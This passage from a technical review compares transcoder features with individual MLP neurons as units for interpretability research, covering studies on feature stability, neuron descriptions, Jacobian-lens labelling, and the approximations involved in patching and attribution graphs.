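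The transcoder features that copy neurons are also important to the model's performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the features that copy those neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoder features that aren't copies of neurons are less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. The pair with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. A label for a feature that isn't a copy may therefore describe something that another training run would not have found.

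They also compared transcoders directly with sparsified MLPs, in which they kept only the strongest few dozen neurons per token. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because the two add opposite vectors.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training one linear map on their combined output |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders did better |
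| Finding a unit that detects a given concept | Neurons did at least as well in all eight comparisons |
| Having a unit for a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders had one for 75.6% of phrases, neurons for almost none |
| Replacement score of the graph | Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons, but transcoders with a fixed number of active features didn't |
| Interpretability of strong activations | About equal |
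| Interpretability over the full range of activations | Transcoders did better |

The top two rows suggest that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's predictions. But the neurons' lead depends on the trained linear map. Without it, the sparsified neurons predicted badly, so a replacement model built from a few dozen neurons per token also needs training.

The two-word phrases give the clearest evidence for using transcoders. The best neuron for a phrase usually distinguished text with the phrase from text without it, but its strongest activation in ordinary web text was almost always on something else, so a researcher would have no reason to label it with the phrase. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to only some of its many small MLPs). They succeeded on 20.1% of phrases there, perhaps because such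 models have many more neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe another case where a transcoder helps. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three layer 22 neurons are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has cleaner "red" features that combine two to four neurons. If later layers respond to such a combination as a whole, "red" is a better node than the three neurons. If they respond to each neuron separately, using the feature as a node simplifies the graph but hides how the model works. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features, and this seems to be the main open question between the two approaches.

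### Can a short description capture a neuron?

The interpretability company Goodfire makes a stronger claim for neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers were wrong to attribute mixed neurons to superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. On this view, a neuron starts with one job and extends to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

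That example also shows why the 90% figure is hard to interpret. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the number depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions more directly. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and write a description of each. Another model then used the descriptions in three tests:

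- **Detection:** it predicted whether a neuron would activate on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** it predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis:** it wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

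The detection result is the least informative, since overly broad labels also do well against random text. Simulation is much harder to pass with a vague label because the predicted activations must be good enough to replace the real ones. The simulation test also measures the effect on the model, whereas the older simulation score measured only correlation.

All this evidence is most convincing for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles.

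The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai asked how many neurons other models need to stay within the same 2.9% (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). Across 23 open models, the share of neurons generally fell with model size, but the number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the expert that processes every token is included, compared with about 8% without it.

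The largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues uses far fewer units, 88 features per token, but only with much larger errors. A graph for one answer also doesn't need every neuron that helps predict ordinary text, as the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement show. The growing numbers are a more serious problem for describing a whole large model neuron by neuron.

### Labelling a neuron by what it adds

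Neurons first seemed uninterpretable mainly because of the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, instead labels neurons by what they add to the output.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, traditionally John. The neuron's automated description doesn't explain why it is active for both topics.

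Shone and Dunlap find such labels with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens accounts for how later layers typically transform a vector, which the ordinary list of promoted tokens does not. It averages the model's Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Applying a layer's map to the output vector of a neuron in that layer gives the tokens that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce.

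Because the map is an average, the label describes a neuron's typical effect and could be wrong on a particular prompt. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. A newer version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and computes a separate map for each group. It then combines the maps using learned weights, mostly to discard the groups that give poor results.

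Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model, so it is reasonable to compare output labels between layers or to put neurons from different layers in one supernode.

The 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing. The "John" neuron adds one concept but responds to two unrelated topics, so the label "John" explains its outgoing edges but not its incoming ones. A researcher studying a prompt about the Gospel would still have to find which earlier neurons activated the neuron, and those would probably differ from the ones that activate it on a prompt about passwords.

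Facts were harder to change than single words. Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths at once. Suppose the right answer leads by 6 logits and 15 neurons contribute 0.4 each. Ablating one leaves a lead of 5.6, so the answer stays the same even if the neuron's label and its edge to the answer are both correct. Ablating one neuron is therefore a poor test of whether it takes part in recalling a fact.

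### How labelling and patching change

Changing a neuron is simpler than changing a transcoder feature. The researcher multiplies the neuron's activation inside the MLP itself, so there is no transcoder approximation to check and no reconstruction error to add back. A neuron also writes to only one layer, so later MLPs can respond normally without the double counting that makes constrained patching necessary for CLTs.

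Multiplying an activation by a negative factor needs more care with gated neurons than with transcoder features, because a neuron's activation can already be negative and its two signs often have different meanings. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative. The "John" neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative. Multiplying that activation by −1 makes it positive, which pushes the model away from "John" and towards whatever the positive sign represents. Setting it to zero only removes the neuron's contribution to "John".

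The edges of a neuron graph are still approximations, because RelP freezes the gates. Suppose a neuron has g = 2 on the original prompt, so that σ(g) is 0.88 and g · σ(g) is 1.76. If suppressing an earlier neuron lowers g to −2, the frozen gate gives a value of −1.76. In the real model, the gate drops to 0.12 and the value is −0.24. The graph therefore predicts a fall of 3.52, while the real fall is 2.00. Pruning also makes the graph incomplete. The full set of neurons accounts for the whole MLP output, but a pruned graph keeps only a few hundred, and the combined effect of the rest can be as hard to explain as an error node.

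It makes sense to label each sign of a neuron with at least what activates it and what it adds. A neuron with several roles may need several activation labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to separate such a neuron's meanings and revise each explanation against the neuron's activations. On three open models, its explanations predicted activations better than those written in one pass. Ready-made material is also becoming easier to find, since Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models in November.

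Neurons can also replace some trained tools outside attribution graphs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The evidence favours neurons in late layers, where many transcoder features just copy them. It also favours neurons for interventions, because the transcoder's imitation of the MLP is a source of error. Transcoders have an advantage in early layers and for narrow concepts such as particular phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only PLTs in most of their experiments, so their results are weaker evidence about CLTs, whose features can combine computation from several layers.

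When a feature such as "red" combines several neurons, a researcher can test whether the model uses the combination as a unit by lowering one neuron and raising another so that the total written in the "red" direction stays the same. If later steps hardly change, the model is probably using the combination, and one "red" node is a fair description. If they change a lot, the neurons have separate effects and the graph should show them separately.
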